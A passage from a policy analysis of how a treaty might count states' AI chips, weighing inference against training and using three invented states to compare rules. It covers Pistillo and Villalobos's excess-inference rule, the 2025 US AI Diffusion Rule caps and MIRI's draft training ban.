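B overtakes C when the weight w exceeds about 0.22, the point at which 0.1 + 0.9w equals 0.3. A's count doubles from the top row to the bottom row, but its share falls. A higher weight raises the share of any state that uses a smaller fraction of its chips for training than the average across all chips, which is 45% here (2.4 million out of 5.3 million). If duties depended on shares, A and C would both want a high weight and only B would resist it. If duties depended on counts, A would resist it too, and C would have no reason to care.

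The weight also determines how much mistakes matter. If inspectors get the training share wrong, the count changes by:

S × (1 − w) × error in t

For the country with a million chips discussed earlier, the plausible range under a training-only count is 220,000 to 656,000. Giving inference a weight of 0.5 narrows the range to between 610,000 and 828,000, and a weight of 1 makes the count a million however the chips are used. A higher weight also reduces the gain from cheating, since each training chip that a state passes off as an inference chip lowers its count by 1 − w. With a weight of 1, inspectors would only have to find the chips, but harmless use would count in full, and B's count would be ten times what it would be if only training counted.

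No measurement gives the right value for w, the weight on inference. The exchange rate between training and inference measures how much of one replaces the other in test scores, not how dangerous an hour of each is. Negotiators could instead choose w based on the error they will accept. If the training share is uncertain by 22 percentage points either way, and the count must be right to within 10% of the chip stock, w must be at least 0.55. This is a practical reason for a fairly high weight, unrelated to risk. The weight that risk justifies depends on the treaty's purpose. A treaty concerned with sudden misuse would count all chips equally, because a state can redirect them within hours. One concerned only with building more capable models would give little weight to ordinary use, but would still have to count the inference used in development.

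### Counting only unusually heavy inference

A single weight treats a thousand short answers like one very long one, although only the long one makes the model more capable. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose to count only inference above the normal level for a model of its size. Their proposal is for training thresholds, and it works in these steps:

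1. Work out the normal inference compute for the model, which grows with roughly the square root of its training compute.
2. Count how many orders of magnitude above that level the developer goes.
3. Convert the excess into training compute. Two to three extra orders of inference are worth about two orders of training. In mathematics and programming, five to six are worth three to four.
4. Add the result to the model's actual training compute and compare the total with the threshold.

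The paper's example is a model trained with 1e24 FLOP that normally uses about 1e11 FLOP for inference. If the developer uses 1e15 instead, the paper counts three extra orders of magnitude of inference, equivalent to two of training. The model then counts as a 1e26 model and crosses the European threshold of 1e25. But the increase from 1e11 to 1e15 is four orders. The paper's earlier example goes from 1e11 to 1e14, so 1e15 is probably a slip. The model crosses the threshold either way, because that takes only a little more than one extra order of training.

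The baseline is a bigger problem. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but their baseline of 1e11 FLOP is about what such a model needs for a single token. By the rules of thumb used earlier, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP has about 91 billion weights and uses 1.8e11 FLOP per token. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes 1.8e14 FLOP, more than three orders of magnitude above the baseline. Applied literally, the rule would move the model over the European threshold whenever someone asked for a page of text. If the baseline were an answer of 560 tokens, or about 1e14 FLOP, three extra orders of magnitude would mean 560,000 tokens, which is closer to what the rule seems meant to catch.

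In a national account, this rule would count none of the inference from state B's chatbots, however many people used them, or from a huge number of short attempts at fraud. Agents' inference would count heavily, since one attempt at a simulated attack can take 100 million tokens. An operator could avoid this by splitting a long task into short requests and passing notes from each to the next. Repeated sampling already consists of separate attempts, so it might go uncounted without any change. The treaty would therefore have to measure inference per task, but a chip's power use and network traffic don't show where a task begins.

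Pistillo and Villalobos say the expense of heavy inference may deter developers from using it to avoid a threshold, but they also see a difficulty with enforcement. Regulators would have to monitor much smaller models in mathematics and programming, where inference can replace the most training compute. Hundreds of models had already been trained with more than 1e23 FLOP by the end of 2024.

### Counting inference only for some models

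A treaty could also spare harmless use by counting inference only when the model is above a set level, or *gate*, of training compute or ability. If g is the share of inference time spent on such models, the formula becomes:

count = S × [t + w × g × (1 − t)]

Suppose w is 1, and half of A's inference and a third of B's uses models above the gate. The counts are 3.0 million for A, 0.4 million for B and 0.3 million for C. B can translate menus with a small model without adding to its count, so it has a reason to use the smallest model that can do the task.

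That incentive is mostly harmless, but a model below the threshold may not be. The cheap model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has already matched Claude Opus 5.5 on one set of programming tasks, and distillation could bring other small models closer to the leading ones. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either treat a distilled model as above the threshold whenever its teacher was, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models.

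A gate based on ability would avoid that problem, but somebody would have to test every model, and the same model could fail with one token budget and pass with another. Either kind of gate also requires inspectors to know which model each chip is running, which they don't need to know for a plain training share. A state that runs its own copies could give inspectors the wrong model name.

Ord suggests two thresholds that don't depend on how much a model is used. The usual threshold, such as 1e26 FLOP, would still apply to most models. A lower one, perhaps 1e24, would apply to models whose developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning. Officials could classify a model once, when its training ended. Ord concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

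The lower threshold would also cover many more developers. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 1e24. Reasoning models were new then, but leading developers now routinely train for long reasoning, so the lower threshold would apply to most of the models that matter and the higher one to few others. A developer could still try to avoid the lower threshold by publishing a model without its final stage of training and letting customers complete it. For state B, the lower threshold would change nothing unless the treaty also counted the chips that run those models.

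### Separate limits for training and inference

If the treaty set separate limits for training and inference, nobody would have to agree on a weight. A state's training account would be S × t, and its inference account would be S × (1 − t).

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes hardware that could enforce such limits in *Keep the Future Human*. An authority could license each chip for a certain amount of training or inference, and the chip would switch off when the allowance ran out. The authority could also fix a chip's location and which other chips it may connect to. For compute accounting, this would be better than inspection, because the chip would not do work beyond the state's allowance. It would need secure hardware that is still years from widespread use.

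The two accounts must not overlap. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* traces all the computation behind an AI output, including the inference, the training of the model and the preparation of its data. If the input came from another model, the appendix also traces the computation behind that input, back to the last point where a human changed it significantly. This method is sensible for measuring the computation behind one answer, but it would be useless for a national total because it would count the whole training run again for every answer. A million answers from a model trained with 1e26 FLOP would come to at least 1e32 FLOP.

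Suppose each state may use up to a million chips for training and a million for inference. State A exceeds each limit by a million chips, and State C is well within both. State B uses 900,000 chips for inference and only 100,000 for training. If it wanted 200,000 more chips for its hospitals, it would have to break the inference limit or claim that the new chips were for training. That claim would be hard to refute, because training also uses inference to generate rollouts and synthetic data. An error of ten percentage points in B's training share would move 100,000 chips between the two counts.

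A limit could apply to each AI system instead of each state. A limit of 1e20 FLOP/s would allow one system to use about 50,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision. That would restrict how fast the system could work, but an operator could run twenty systems at once, each just under the limit. Limits on single systems address concerns about one very powerful AI better than concerns about large fleets.

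### The American chip caps of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the closest thing in law to a national chip account. This American export rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could import the chips almost freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could hardly import them at all. The rule capped each remaining country's imports at 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027.

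CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives the limit for each country as 49,901 H100-equivalents. A government that gave security assurances could get up to twice as much. Chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting toward the limit.

The cap did not distinguish between training and inference, so within each capped country the rule in effect gave inference a weight of 1. But the agency justified the cap only in terms of training, saying it needed to restrict quantities of chips "sufficient to train" the most advanced models. It based the separate limits for individual companies on the size of the clusters that such training requires, and aimed to keep them about a year behind. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* likewise infers that one purpose was to concentrate the training of leading models in the United States and trusted partners.

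Other parts of the rule did depend on how computing power was used. Companies in allied countries had to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by the rule. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a new warning sign for cloud providers whose customers trained advanced models. The rule also controlled the export of model weights, and Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* notes that this control counted the operations used for training and fine-tuning but not the collection of data. The rule placed no new restrictions on using American models over the internet, so a capped country could buy as much inference abroad as it wanted.

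The cap was a fairly loose limit on training. If a country had put all 49,901 H100-equivalents into one cluster at 30% utilisation, it could have finished a run of 1e26 FLOP in about 39 days, though in practice many buyers would have shared the chips. The cap limited inference more tightly for some countries than for others. The same allocation would have covered about 19,700 GB200s, enough to run from 80,000 agents with very long inputs to 3.4 million short conversations at once, which might be plenty for a small country.

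A full allocation of H100s would have used about 73 megawatts, much less than Malaysia had planned for. CSIS cites projections that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, nearly half of it suited to the latest AI chips. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, alone expected to lease 628 megawatts there.

CSIS also warns that the cap would shrink as chips improved, from about 50,000 H100s to 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. The number of chips would fall, but their combined rated speed would stay the same. The country would still lose ground to countries without a cap. For inference, the cap might loosen over time, because it did not count memory bandwidth and a buyer could choose chips that run more agents for the same rated speed.

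The exceptions were so large that the cap did not really limit a country's total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips owned by companies with an approved security status did not count toward the host country's cap. Each approved company from a capped country could have about 320,000 H100-equivalents there by 2027. Three such companies plus the ordinary allocation would have covered all of state B's million chips. Companies from allied countries could get a wider approval, but could place no more than 7% of their computing power in any one capped country.

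Small orders did not count towards the national allocation either. Each buyer could import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, so thirty buyers could have imported slightly more than one country's allocation. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* identifies small orders and purchases within the national caps as the remaining routes for Chinese companies to get computing power through third parties.

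The caps' effectiveness is unknown because the government did not enforce the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) still described the rule as unenforced a year later. The copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still contained the 7% limit.

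### A ban on large training runs

MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, puts its strictest limits on training and lets inference continue. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would apply these rules everywhere:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 1e24 FLOP | Banned |
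| Training between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Training below 1e22 FLOP | Free |
| Running existing models | Allowed |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Only in monitored facilities |

The draft does not add up each state's risk, but its rules can be described with the same weights. Its training limits do not count inference, so inference has a weight of 0 there. The monitoring requirement covers nearly all chips regardless of use, which gives inference a weight of 1. Inspectors would begin by determining whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would need continuous physical access at first, but could reduce it once the chips had tamper-resistant controls.

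Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would cover even a modest company's server room. An unmonitored group of that size could still carry out training that needs approval. At 30% utilisation, it can do 1e22 FLOP in about 12 days and 3e23 in a year, though it would take more than three years to reach 1e24. The limit leaves a wider gap for inference, because small groups of chips do not need fast links to each other. A state could spread 16,000 H100-equivalents across a thousand sites and run at least 25,000 agents on them without exceeding the limit at any site.

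The draft would affect the three invented states differently. C would lose the main use of its chips. A would have to stop its largest training runs but could use those chips for inference instead, and B could carry on almost as before. Because the draft doesn't limit the amount of inference, states that wanted more from AI would have a strong reason to run existing models for longer and in greater numbers. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, and they admit that advances in capabilities or methods would make the agreement less effective. If developers found much better ways to use inference, the training ban wouldn't cover them, and the agreement would have to rely on its research restrictions.

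### What each rule encourages

Each rule makes some behaviour cheaper, and a state does not have to cheat to take advantage of it.

| Rule | What it rewards | How a state could game it | Effect on states that mainly use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | Moving chips from training to inference | Pass training off as inference | Almost no duties, however many agents they run |
| Whole stock | Having fewer chips | Hide chips or use chips abroad | The same duties per chip as states that train |
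| Weight between 0 and 1 | The same shift from training, less strongly | Pass training off as inference, for a smaller gain | Duties rise with use, but more slowly than with training |
| Only heavy inference | Short answers | Split long tasks into short requests | Light for chatbots, heavy for agents |
| Only models above a gate | Using smaller models | Distil strong models into ones below the gate | Depends on how much they use the leading models |
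| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Models without training for long reasoning | Leave that training to customers | None, unless running the models also counts |
| Separate limits | Filling both limits | Move work to the account with room left | A ceiling on use, with training capacity to spare |
| American chip caps | Gaining approved status, or buying inference abroad | Spread purchases among many small buyers | Severe if they planned large data centres of their own |
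| Training ban with monitored inference | More inference on existing models | Scatter chips among small sites | Use continues under inspection |

A state can escape the whole-stock rule by renting chips abroad only if the treaty charges the state that hosts the chips. The other methods of gaming depend on what the chips do, so they are harder to prevent by changing which state is charged.

### Does counting inference tax adoption?

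State B has the strongest objection to a high weight. Counting inference in full raises its total from 100,000 to a million chips, although the state has built no dangerous model. If each additional chip in a hospital or tax office brought more obligations, the treaty would work like a tax on using AI. Other policies aim to encourage AI use. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls on the American government to give researchers wider access to both inference and training compute. Even the Diffusion Rule's text mentioned advanced models' potential benefits for healthcare, education and food supplies.

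The rule's reception suggests how states might react. CSIS objects to the argument that caps do little harm because few of the capped countries were going to compete in AI. It argues that telling a country it would never have won is very different from saying "you are not allowed to try". It warns that capped countries might work together to build more modest AI tools of their own, or turn to China's open models. Kharon reports that the Trump administration, when it dropped the rule, also complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Both objected to limits that one country imposed on others, and states might accept more from a treaty they had helped to write. But B would still compare its duties with its neighbours', and it could refuse to join.

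A training-only account is also biased, because it favours states that finished their training early. Once state A has trained its models, it could switch its remaining 2 million training chips to inference, and its count would fall to zero even though it ran the largest fleet of agents of the three. State C, still trying to catch up, would keep its full count of 300,000. C could therefore object to a weight of zero as reasonably as B objects to a high one.

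Under one rule, each state has an allowance of inference that does not count, and any inference above it counts in full. Suppose A has 300 million people, B 150 million and C 20 million, and the treaty sets the allowance at four H100-equivalents for every thousand people.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training chips | 2.00 million | 0.10 million | 0.30 million |
| Inference chips | 2.00 million | 0.90 million | 0 |
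| Inference allowance | 1.20 million | 0.60 million | 0.08 million |
| Count with the allowance | 2.80 million | 0.40 million | 0.30 million |
| Share | 80% | 11% | 9% |

B's count is less than half of what it is under the whole-stock rule. But the allowance restores the incentive to disguise training as inference, which equal weighting had removed. Inference chips within the allowance aren't counted, so a state with unused allowance lowers its count by one for every training chip it disguises. C could hide 80,000 training chips this way. Inspectors would again have to tell training from inference.

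An allowance covering all chips, whether used for training or inference, would avoid this. Each state would subtract its allowance from its total stock, leaving 2.8 million chips for A, 0.4 million for B and 0.22 million for C, and nobody would need to know the training share. But some training would also go uncounted. C's allowance of 80,000 chips could complete a training run of 1e26 FLOP in about 24 days at 30% utilisation, so the treaty would need a separate limit on large runs. If chips count against the state that hosts them, companies might also move their chips to populous countries with unused allowances, and those countries might sell the use of those allowances.

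The other answer is to attach lighter duties to inference. A state's training compute could determine its limits, while its total chip stock would determine only how much monitoring it had to accept. MIRI's draft has roughly this structure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes the milder proposal that domestic regulators monitor inference compute along with data and new algorithms.

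Monitoring need not become much more burdensome as a state adopts more AI. Inspectors could estimate a country's training share to within two percentage points from a random sample of 3,200 chip-hours, whether the country had 1 million chips or 4 million. They would have more buildings to visit as the number of chips grew, and B would have to let them into places such as hospitals and ministries. Some governments might prefer a limit on their chips. Monitoring also wouldn't stop an attack. If B turned its agents to attacks overnight, inspectors might notice in the morning, but the treaty would still need someone with the authority and the means to shut the chips down.
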